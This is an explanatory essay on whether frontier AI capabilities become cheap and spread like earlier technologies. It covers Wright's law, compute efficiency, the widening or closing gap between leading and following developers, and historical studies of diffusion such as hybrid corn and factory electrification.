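# Whether frontier AI capabilities get cheaper and spread like earlier technologies, and what halts diffusion

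## Experience curves, diffusion and three meanings of "cheaper AI"

Many products get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and many of those then spread across the world, as transistors and solar panels did. Other technologies worked but stayed rare, or spread and then declined. Supersonic passenger flight is the best-known example, and nuclear power in several countries is another.

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Building one takes an enormous amount of computation, and running it for millions of customers takes much more. People who study these models disagree about whether they will become cheap and widespread, as transistors did, or stay expensive and rare, as supersonic airliners did. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount comes from the word "cheaper", which people use for at least two different prices and sometimes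 for something that is not a price.

### Wright's law

An experience curve is a plot of a product's unit cost against the total number of units ever made. For many products the curve falls in a regular way: each time cumulative production doubles, unit cost drops by roughly the same percentage. Wright's law is the claim that this holds. In symbols,

C(Z) = C0 (Z/Z0)^(-a)

Here Z is cumulative production and C(Z) is the unit cost at that point. Z0 and C0 are their values at a chosen starting date, and the constant a sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(-a), so each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction 1 - 2^(-a), which economists call the learning rate.

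If the learning rate is 20%, then 2^(-a) is 0.8 and a is about 0.32. After ten doublings, cumulative production is 1,024 times its starting level, and unit cost has fallen to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting level.

Modest differences in the learning rate matter a lot over ten doublings. At 5% the product still costs 60% of its starting price, while at 40% it costs about 0.6%. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1984 survey in which the vast majority of measured learning rates lay between 5% and 40%. It adds that minerals and fossil fuels mostly have a rate close to zero, because their cost has hardly fallen over the long run. Learning can also be negative, meaning that each further unit costs more than the last, which matters for the later discussion of nuclear power.

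Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so each reduction requires more production than the last. A firm that has built 100 aircraft must build another 100 for the next reduction and 200 more for the one after that. Ten doublings would bring the total to 102,400. A product with few buyers therefore goes through few doublings, whatever its learning rate.

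The law is named after T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967) records that, by his own account, he began studying how cost varied with quantity in 1922. Wright thought the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far fell by a constant proportion each time that number doubled; later writers mostly apply the law to the cost of the latest unit. He found that materials and overhead also got cheaper with quantity. His evidence was thin by modern standards. *Learning by New Experiences* (Mishina) reports that one of his data series had fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40. Wright attributed the fall to causes that included workers getting better at the job, fewer interruptions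 from design changes, and set-up time spread over more aircraft.

The pattern became a planning tool in wartime aircraft production. According to *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964), the fourth plane typically took 80% as much direct labour as the second, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. Hirschmann argued that other industries had missed the same pattern in their own records. His main case was oil refining, where a 1942 plant could be matched in 1955 for a third of the cost, after adjusting for inflation. That fits an 80% curve, though Hirschmann drew it through only two points.

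The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, extended the idea from factory labour to whole industries and coined the term "experience curve" in 1966. *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, written a few years later by the firm's founder, Bruce Henderson, describes how the firm plotted semiconductor prices against the industry's accumulated output. Some prices fell steadily, by about 25% after inflation each time accumulated output doubled. Others held for a long time and then dropped steeply. Henderson concluded that the effect appears in "any business, any industry, any cost element, anywhere", but the near-zero rates for minerals and fuels contradict this. His semiconductor data were also prices, which include the seller's profit margin. Most of the evidence on AI has the same limitation, because developers publish what they charge and seldom what they spend.

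Labour per unit can fall much faster than price, as it did for the Boeing B-17 bomber that Mishina studied. Direct labour per airframe fell by almost 90%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Over the whole production run, the price the government paid fell by only about 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824. The labour curve did not cover materials, which made up most of the aircraft's cost.

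### Does making more cause the fall?

An experience curve is a correlation with several possible explanations. Workers and engineers may learn by producing. Large factories may have lower unit costs than small ones, regardless of learning. Costs may also fall for some outside reason, and the lower prices then attract more buyers and raise production. Historical records rarely show which explanation is right, because cumulative and yearly output both tend to rise over time.

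The main rival to Wright's law as a forecasting method is the time trend, which assumes that cost falls by a steady percentage each year, however much is produced. If cumulative output doubles every year, a 20% learning rate and a 20% annual fall predict the same costs. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both methods on data for 51 products and technologies and found that they forecast about equally well, because cumulative output tended to grow at a steady rate. Their forecasts differ when production suddenly speeds up or slows down.

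The Second World War provided such a break. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production, where demand depended on the needs of the battlefield and very little on price. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to accumulated experience and to the passage of time, with large differences between products. Hours per unit on one Ford armoured car kept falling even after monthly output collapsed in 1944, while hours per airframe at Boeing's B-17 plant rose again, to 21,357, as the plant wound production down. Making more of something probably does lower its cost, on average, but a forecaster who credits the whole fall to production will overestimate how much the next doubling of cumulative production will lower costs.

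### Diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among those who could make or use it. The share of potential users who have adopted a technology typically follows an S-shaped curve over time. Adoption starts slowly, while the product is expensive and unfamiliar and few people have seen it work. It speeds up as buyers copy one another and suppliers multiply, then levels off when most of those who want the product have it, which can be well short of all potential users.

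Falling cost is one cause of rising adoption. Buyers also need to know about the product and have a use for it, and they may need equipment or skills to go with it. The law has to allow it, and whoever controls the supply has to be willing to sell. The lack of any one of these can hold back a cheap technology, and historians of technology have studied many such cases. Here, a stall means a halt or reversal in diffusion after a technology has been shown to work.

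Cost and diffusion also affect each other. Under Wright's law, each new buyer adds to cumulative production and so lowers the cost for the next one. By the same logic, a technology that starts out too expensive for most buyers never accumulates the production that would have made it affordable.

### How developers make, run and sell AI models

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well and performs the tasks its developer wants. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers. This cost does not grow with use, so the training cost per customer is much lower with a hundred million customers than with a thousand.

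Inference is the computation that runs a finished model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) stresses that every use incurs this cost again, so having more users does not dilute it. Inference has become more important because many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer. Longer working often gives a better answer, and the customer pays for all of it.

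Developers measure and price inference in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that a customer sends to its top public model and $40 per million that the model writes back, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Prices vary widely between models. In its GPT-6 family, OpenAI listed $50 per million output tokens for the largest model, Astra, and 50 cents for the smallest, Luna. The price of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and one model may need ten times as many as another to finish the same work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes the model as trained to complete tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

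An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Customers can reach a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners, who set the price and can withdraw the service. With an open-weight model, any company with suitable hardware can sell inference, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats open-weight prices as a cleaner measure of technical progress than closed-model prices. Downloading the parameters is free, but a large model still needs expensive machines, so not everyone can run one themselves.

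### Three things people mean by "cheaper"

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price of a given level of performance at a given date. Tracking it means choosing a test and a score, then checking at intervals how much the cheapest model that reaches that score costs to run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini reached about 27% accuracy using some 43 million output tokens. In December 2025 GPT-5.2, on a low-effort setting, reached the same level with about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the whole job cost about a third as much.

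The frontier price is the price of running the most capable model available at a given date. The model being priced changes whenever a better one comes out, so the frontier price can rise in the same year that the price of a fixed capability falls sharply. Gundlach and colleagues' explanation can be illustrated in dollars. Suppose the best model does a task for $1. A year later, the price of inference has fallen tenfold, so the same quality of work costs 10 cents. But the new best model does the task slightly better by using 100 times as much inference, so running it costs $10. They found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold per year, while the cost of running the record-holding model on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold per year.

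List prices per token for frontier models have both risen and fallen. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at twice the price of its previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8. That was still less than half what the company charged for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more restricted model, and Fable 5.2 has since launched at a fifth less than Fable 5. The trend in frontier prices therefore depends a good deal on which models are counted as available, and to whom.

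Access and use refer to how many people and organisations have a capability and use it. Price affects this number but doesn't determine it. Mythos Preview went to a small set of approved users from April 2026, and other companies could not get it by offering more money. Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public with its answers on security, biology and chemistry blocked, and kept Mythos 5, the same model without those blocks, for what Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as a trusted access programme. Heavy use can also come with high bills. Uber gave 5,000 engineers a coding agent that cost between $500 and $2,000 per person per month and used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up*.

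Two people can therefore both be right when one says that AI became far cheaper in a given year and the other says that it became far more expensive, and they have a real dispute only if they are talking about the same quantity.

One question is whether AI prices fall because developers and chipmakers have produced more, or would fall anyway with time and research. If production drives the fall, a slump in investment would slow it. Another question is whether the best model will keep costing more to build and run each year, and how many organisations could still afford one. Forecasts also depend on whether chips keep getting cheaper and how many months other developers take to match the leader. Even a short delay may matter if the newest capability is the one that confers an advantage. A historical question is why supersonic flight, nuclear power and certain chemical processes stalled after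 engineers had proved that they worked, and whether AI faces any of the same obstacles.

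## The view that capabilities become cheap, and the view that the lead stays expensive

Many people who follow AI prices expect any capability that exists today to become affordable to almost everyone within a few years. Others agree but expect the best models to stay expensive and in few hands, because the leading developers will use the improvements that lower costs to build something better. The two groups largely agree on why costs fall, but disagree about how far ahead the leaders will stay and what that lead is worth.

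Appenzeller (2024) argued in *Welcome to LLMflation* that a rapid fall in the cost of some basic input drives each big technology cycle, as cheaper transistors drove the spread of the personal computer, and that AI inference was getting cheaper even faster. At late-2024 prices, a model as good as GPT-3 could process every word a person speaks in a year, at ten hours of talking a day, for about $2. He concluded that each tenfold fall in cost makes some new products worth building. His firm, a16z, invests in companies that build such products, which gives him an interest in that conclusion. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* similarly predicts that, if the price trends hold, "any AI capability that exists today will soon be available for very cheap".

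### Compute efficiency and its two effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of why AI capabilities get cheaper. "Compute" means computation as a resource that developers buy. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell because better hardware performed more operations per dollar and better algorithms achieved more with each operation.

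Let i be the money a developer spends on compute for training. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, b = f_h(i). Algorithms turn the operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Together they give

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Pilz and colleagues call f_c compute efficiency. Both f_h and f_a improve over time, so the same spending yields better performance each year. Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as a model's error in predicting text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving a coding problem, and the model gains it when its performance passes some threshold.

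Better compute efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect). On a graph with spending along the bottom and performance up the side, the access effect is a shift of the curve to the left, and the performance effect is a shift upwards.

Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to data. Tucker and colleagues asked whether algorithms that learn from fewer examples would weaken the companies that hold the most data. In their model, performance f(d) always rises with the amount of data d, but beyond some point each extra example helps less. Better data efficiency replaces f(d) with f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d, so every developer performs as if it had more data. Newcomers gain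 from this, but Tucker and colleagues thought large companies might gain more. For example, if better recommendations raise customer engagement by 5%, a company with more customers earns more as a result.

Pilz and colleagues then describe how three kinds of actor reach a hypothetical Capability X. Large compute investors spend heavily to build the best models. Secondary actors, such as companies that put AI into their own products, spend a moderate amount. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small groups. At first nobody can afford X. Large investors reach it after one round of efficiency gains and secondary actors after a second. After a third, an individual can train a model with X, but by then the large investors are well past it.

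In this basic version, everyone's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and people can use only the models they train themselves. Without the last assumption, capabilities spread faster, because people can also rent a closed model or download an open-weight one. Dropping the other two assumptions mostly helps the leaders.

### The argument that the gap itself shrinks

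The access effect makes old capabilities cheap but doesn't by itself bring followers any closer to the leaders. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they do get closer. A "meek" model, in their terms, is one that a developer trains or runs on a small budget. Their argument starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a language model improves with training compute:

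L(C) = A C^(-α) + L0

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. C is effective compute, meaning operations adjusted for better algorithms. L0 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. They use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7. Because α is so small, doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the loss above the floor.

They compare a meek developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Hardware improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms 2.8 times, and both developers benefit. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9 times a year and the leader's 14 times. After t years the gap between them is

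ΔL = A (3.9^t C0)^(-α) - A (14^t C0)^(-α)

where C0 is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start. The gap begins at zero, widens, and then closes, because both terms shrink towards zero. It peaks at

t = [1 / (α ln g_i)] × ln[ ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a) ]

where g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's spending. With the values above, the peak comes after about 3.3 years. An older estimate of α, 0.057, moves it to roughly a decade, so the model gives a much firmer answer on whether the gap closes than on when.

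With their numbers, the gap is about 0.20 at its peak, 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten the leader spends about $340 million on a run to stay 0.09 ahead of someone who spends $1,000. By year twenty the formula puts the leader's spending above $100 trillion, about the world's annual output, so spending won't follow the later part of the curve. That doesn't undo the argument, because the gap hardly changed when they tried versions in which the growth in spending slows or stops after five years.

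By the paper's formula, an ideal judge who accepts a 5% chance of error needs about 13 tokens of text to tell which model predicts better when the gap is 0.20, and about 265 tokens, still only a long paragraph, when it is 0.01. A human reader would need far more.

A similar argument applies to people who only want to run models. Gundlach and colleagues assume, based on the fall in inference prices, that a user with a fixed budget per token can afford a model nine times larger each year. On that assumption, the user can soon afford the leader's own model, and the gap drops to zero. This holds only if the leader sells that model at close to the cost of running it, or if someone else offers an equally capable one.

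Their data give stronger support to the claim about running models than to the claim about training them. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best models. When they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training cost, the results were inconclusive, and the gap appeared to stay constant or even widen. They also say their theoretical model may fail when developers train AI models on AI-generated data or by trial and error, because it assumes that AI models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text.

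### Why leaders spend the savings

Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the lead stays expensive. He runs Anthropic and was making the case for limits on chip sales to China, so he had a stake in the answer. He wrote that companies put everything they save through greater efficiency into building more capable models, for as long as their money lasts, and he thought people were wrong to picture AI as one product of constant quality that gets cheaper. For example, suppose a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An improvement that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million, but a company that had planned to spend $100 million still spends at least that much and gets a better model.

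This depends on better models being worth much more than current ones. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that greater efficiency would let companies spend less if better models merely did the same jobs, but that if better models open up new markets, such as agents that can do most remote work, companies will compete to reach them and spend more. So far they have spent more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold each year.

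Leaders may also get more out of each improvement. Pilz and colleagues note that they can keep discoveries to themselves. For example, OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Some leaders also design their own chips, and some algorithms work better at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models using the transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones, and the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating from such results, they estimate that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 made training several thousand times more efficient at 2023 frontier scale, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient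 for a run of 10^16 operations.

That is less bad for small developers than it looks, because 10^16 operations cost about ten cents at the rate assumed in *Meek Models*. The 2023 scale in the extrapolation, about 10^22 operations, costs roughly $130,000, so a company with a few million dollars would already have captured nearly all of the historical gain. The finding hurts such a company only if the next big idea requires a scale it can't reach.

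Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found signs of both the access effect and the leaders' advantage in data on 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They estimated how much of each model's MMLU-Pro score came from training compute, progress shared by all developers, and its own developer's skills. For the best models, compute accounted for roughly 80% to 90% of performance, and the compute used for the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Over the same period, the compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. This statistical method could attribute to compute the effect of something that grew alongside it, though results were similar on a test of mathematics problems.

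Efficiency gains that everyone shares can't close a gap in spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this point about companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute, and considers whether they could gain more than the leaders do by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. It argues that only training on outputs clearly favours the follower, and that even this probably doesn't make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

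### Illustration: a capability that costs $100 million

Suppose a leader trains a model with a new capability for $100 million. Each year, better algorithms multiply compute efficiency by 3 and better hardware multiplies it by 1.5, for a combined factor of 4.5. These are round numbers close to published estimates. A follower has a fixed budget of $5 million per training run.

After one year the same capability costs $22 million to train. After two years it costs $4.9 million, which the follower can afford. The wait is ln(100/5) / ln(4.5), or 1.99 years. An organisation with $250,000 would have to wait about four years.

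Now suppose the leader multiplies its spending by 3.5 each year. By the time the follower matches the leader's starting capability, the leader is spending $1.2 billion per run, or 245 times the follower's budget, up from 20 times at the start. The follower also waits longer for each new generation. It matches the capability the leader reaches after one year, for $350 million, 2.8 years after the leader does. For the capability the leader reaches after two years, the wait is 3.7 years.

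The scaling law from *Meek Models* gives a quite different picture of the same two developers. By year five the follower is 3.4 years behind the leader, up from two years when it first caught up with the original capability, but the gap in loss between them is more than a third smaller than at the start. The smaller gap in loss matters more to someone who needs a model to draft letters, while the longer lag matters more to someone competing with the leader to sell the newest capability.

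Much of this depends on who raises spending. If the leader stays at $100 million, the follower is always two years behind. If both raise their spending 3.5-fold a year, the follower stays 1.1 years behind. Pilz and colleagues' result that large investors keep their advantage holds even without an increase in spending, but the lead widens only if spending rises.

### What a lead is worth

Some tasks have a ceiling, a point beyond which better performance is impossible or useless. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody needs a billion-dollar model to do it. Near a ceiling, further efficiency gains do little for the leader but still help everyone else catch up, so the lead disappears. In chess, for example, a computer's victory over Garry Kasparov was once a surprise, and now any cheap smartphone can beat a world champion.

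Tucker and colleagues warned that a system's value can keep rising even as its score approaches the maximum. If a system does each task correctly with probability p, it completes p/(1-p) tasks on average before its first mistake. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point, but the average run without a mistake grows from 99 tasks to 999. For a company that wants to leave a system unattended, that gain may determine whether the system is useful.

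*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Meek Models*, turned this into a general rule. It considers two developers whose effective compute, C, grows exponentially at different rates. For any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap between their scores eventually closes. Without an upper limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log(log C), which grows very slowly. The rule assumes that the score grows fairly smoothly with compute.

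The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has no upper limit. Suppose a task consists of n steps and the model fails at each one with probability ε. The model finishes half of its attempts when n is about 0.69/ε, so a 1% failure rate allows about 69 steps and a 0.1% rate about 690. The failure rates of rich and poor developers' models can therefore both approach zero while the gap between the lengths of task they can finish keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right, and a cheap model eventually serves this engineer as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and will always prefer the expensive model.

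This is probably the main point of disagreement. People who expect convergence are mostly thinking of jobs that a model can do well enough. People who expect a lasting lead are mostly thinking of jobs where doing more always brings further benefit. Both kinds of job exist, and we cannot tell from the rule which accounts for more of the economy.

In some markets the leader keeps its position even after others match its product. A company that builds its model into a popular search engine or office software makes it inconvenient for users to switch. It can also use early profits to build at a scale that newcomers can't afford, or to shut them out. Economists call these winner-takes-all effects, and they can keep a market concentrated long after the technology has become cheap.

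In zero-sum uses, one side's gain is the other's loss. A trading firm profits by being slightly faster than its rivals, and a lawyer wins by having the better argument. If every firm's model becomes ten times better, their relative positions don't change, and the firm with the best model still wins more often. Customers in these fields may keep paying frontier prices for a small advantage, which also gives the leading AI developer money for its next model.

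Most dangerous uses don't depend on having the best model, because the harm may need only a fixed level of skill. A model that can reliably help a novice reproduce a software attack is a problem whether or not better models exist. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to discover such capabilities first, and the access effect to then bring them to many more people. In the meantime, a leader could use its stronger model to find and repair weaknesses. They doubt this works everywhere, since in biology a defender with a better model may still not find a cure for an agent that a weaker model helped to design.

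### What each view needs, and what happens if efficiency gains slow

The expectation that capabilities become cheap depends on efficiency gains continuing and reaching people outside the leading companies. The size of those gains is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms improved about fourfold or fivefold a year, depending on which family of models serves as the baseline, and one of its two ranges runs from no improvement to tenfold. A LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, suggests a far higher figure for followers who reproduce an existing level of performance, though the discussion there includes the view that 60 is too high and 3 is too low.

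The illustration is sensitive to this number. The follower still has $5 million, and the leader starts at $100 million and multiplies its spending by 3.5 each year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain from hardware | Wait for the original capability | Leader's spending per run by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60× | 1.5× | 8 months | $230 million |
| 3× | 1.5× | 2.0 years | $1.2 billion |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 3.7 years | $10 billion |
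| none | 1.5× | 7.4 years | $1 trillion |
| none | none | never | no limit |

The wait is also 3.7 years if algorithms still improve threefold a year for the leader but only 1.5-fold for the follower, because the leader keeps the rest secret. The dates vary a lot with the rate of improvement, but any steady gain eventually brings the capability within reach, and only a complete stop prevents that.

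Slower algorithmic gains also hurt the leader, which must then rely almost entirely on higher spending for progress. Its lead can last and keep widening only if someone keeps supplying the money, and the lower rows of the table show how soon that money runs out. A single training run costing $1 trillion is hard to imagine, so if algorithms stopped improving, the leader's spending would probably level off before the follower caught up. In the main illustration, a leader that stopped raising its spending at $1.2 billion would stay 3.7 years ahead, but its lead would stop growing.

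Algorithmic progress may depend on spending. If most algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, then a halt in spending would slow that progress too, and followers would take longer to match existing capabilities. Fogelson and colleagues treat the revenue that AI systems earn as one of the most important measures of their capabilities, because the leader can keep spending enough to stay ahead only while customers pay enough to fund it.

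## The view that cheap technologies can still spread slowly or stop

Economists who study diffusion have mostly found that cost is one of several obstacles to adoption, whereas both camps in the last section treat it as the main one. They found that farms, firms and countries often took decades to adopt technologies that already worked. Some writers on AI expect it to spread slowly too.

### Hybrid corn and the size of the gain

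Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing specially inbred lines. In the 1930s it yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary seed. Iowa farmers planted 6% of their corn land with it in 1935 and 90% in 1940, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10% until after 1948. To explain such differences, the economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to records from 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

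P = K / (1 + e^(-(a + bt)))

P is the share of corn land under hybrids in year t, and K is the ceiling where the share levels off. The constant b sets how fast the share rises, and a sets when it begins to climb. The yearly increase is b × P × (K - P)/K, so the share grows slowly at the start and end. With b at 1, the share takes about four years to climb from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and with b at 0.5 it takes about eight. The Iowa figures imply a b of about 1.

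Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explains hybrid corn's late start in the South mainly by supply. A hybrid bred for one region's growing season does not suit another's, so breeders had to develop new ones region by region. Seed companies went first where they expected to sell the most, and southern research stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s. As a result, many southern farmers had no good hybrid to buy for years.

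Once good hybrid seed was on sale, how quickly farmers adopted it depended on how much they gained from it. The percentage gain was similar everywhere, but a 15% gain is nine extra bushels on an acre that yields 60 and three on an acre that yields 20. Farmers with higher yields and more acres of corn switched faster. Yield and corn acreage also explained much of the difference in the share of corn land where adoption levelled off. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, that share was 30% to 60%, because hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated fields. Griliches expected better hybrids to raise it.

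He also tried, without success, to explain the speed of adoption by farmers' standard of living. Farmers on poor corn land were usually poor themselves, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. The western plains were an exception, since farmers there weren't especially poor but still adopted slowly.

### Firms that copy one another

Edwin Mansfield's 1961 paper followed the spread of 12 innovations among large companies in four industries, as Metcalfe recounts in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* adds that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to start using one.

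In his model, some fraction of the firms that have not yet adopted an innovation do so in each period. That fraction rises with the share of firms already using the innovation, because their experience makes it look less risky, and with its profitability. It falls as the required investment grows. Adoption again follows a logistic curve. Profitability and the size of the investment accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in how fast the 12 innovations spread. The sample is too small to give the exact figure much weight, but the finding fits the one on corn.

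Adopters can also take years to fully replace an old technology after they start using a new one. Of 30 randomly chosen railways that Mansfield studied, more than 70% took over eight years to switch from steam to diesel locomotives, and 10% took over 14.

Some local branches of the American painters' union also slowed adoption of the spray gun by refusing to use it. Innovations spread more slowly when users had to learn new skills, or when several organisations had to change at once. Metcalfe adds that the older technology often improves under competition, which makes it harder to displace. He also warns that several different processes can produce an S-shaped curve, so a good fit doesn't prove that firms were imitating one another.

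### Factories built around a steam engine

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known version of this argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He was answering economists who wondered why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. He restated the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts running through the building, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many used them to drive groups of machines through the same shafts and belts. This "group drive" added equipment without changing how the factory worked. The big savings came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Owners could then redesign the building and move materials through it in a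 better order.

Edison opened central power stations for lighting in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors made up less than half of one percent of the mechanical power capacity in American manufacturing. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and did not pass half until the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged in the same decade, and David found a strong association between the surge and the spread of unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor.

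Factory electrification is weaker evidence that a low price isn't enough, because the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902. It then fell by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Factories electrified fastest in absolute terms when the price was falling fastest, so price and factory redesign probably both mattered. David shows more convincingly that the benefit arrived long after the first purchase and depended on changes the electricity supplier could not make for its customers.

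David warned against using this history to predict a timetable for computers. He thought the close numerical resemblances between the two cases might be coincidental, and that the path of any new technology depends on business decisions and policies nobody has made yet.

### How soon a technology arrives and how much people use it

Cross-country studies distinguish adoption lag from intensity of use. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Intensity of use is how much of it people there use once it has arrived, adjusted for the country's income. A country can get its first telephones early and still have few a century later.

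*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies came from transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steel and electricity. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn had to infer most of these lags, because records seldom show when a technology first arrived. A country with few telephones may have started late, or started early and bought few, and the number of telephones alone doesn't show which. They therefore used the shape of the growth curve. In their model, a technology is a series of ever better versions. A country that has just begun has few versions, so each new one adds a lot and use climbs steeply. Later versions add proportionally less, so the curve flattens. How much the curve bends shows how long ago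 the country began, while intensity moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

The method needs long records. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, which put the average lag at 47 years, covered 1,278 pairs of a technology and a country but produced precise and plausible estimates for only two-thirds of them. The standard deviation was 39 years, nearly as large as the average, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular technology. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, and differences between countries explained 18%. Newer technologies also arrived faster than older ones, a trend that began long before digital technology.

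*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) applies a similar method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also estimates how intensively countries used them. The average adoption lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, the difference in lags between rich and poor countries shrank, but the difference in intensity grew. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the paper's model, the estimated diffusion patterns reproduced about three-quarters of the increase in this income gap.

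They did not try to explain why intensity diverged. Their model represents the causes as a kind of tax on using a technology, which could stand for political resistance, a lack of credit, or missing complements such as roads for lorries. We therefore can't tell from the result whether a fall in price would close the gap.

All these studies followed technologies that mattered enough for someone to keep records. Mansfield chose important innovations, and Comin and Mestieri chose major ones. The studies are good evidence that successful technologies spread slowly and level off at different levels of use. They are much weaker evidence of how often a working technology stalls, as supersonic airliners did, because a technology that failed early is unlikely to appear in the data.

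### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people and institutions setting much of the pace. They separate three stages: inventing AI methods, such as large language models, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up the other two stages as much.

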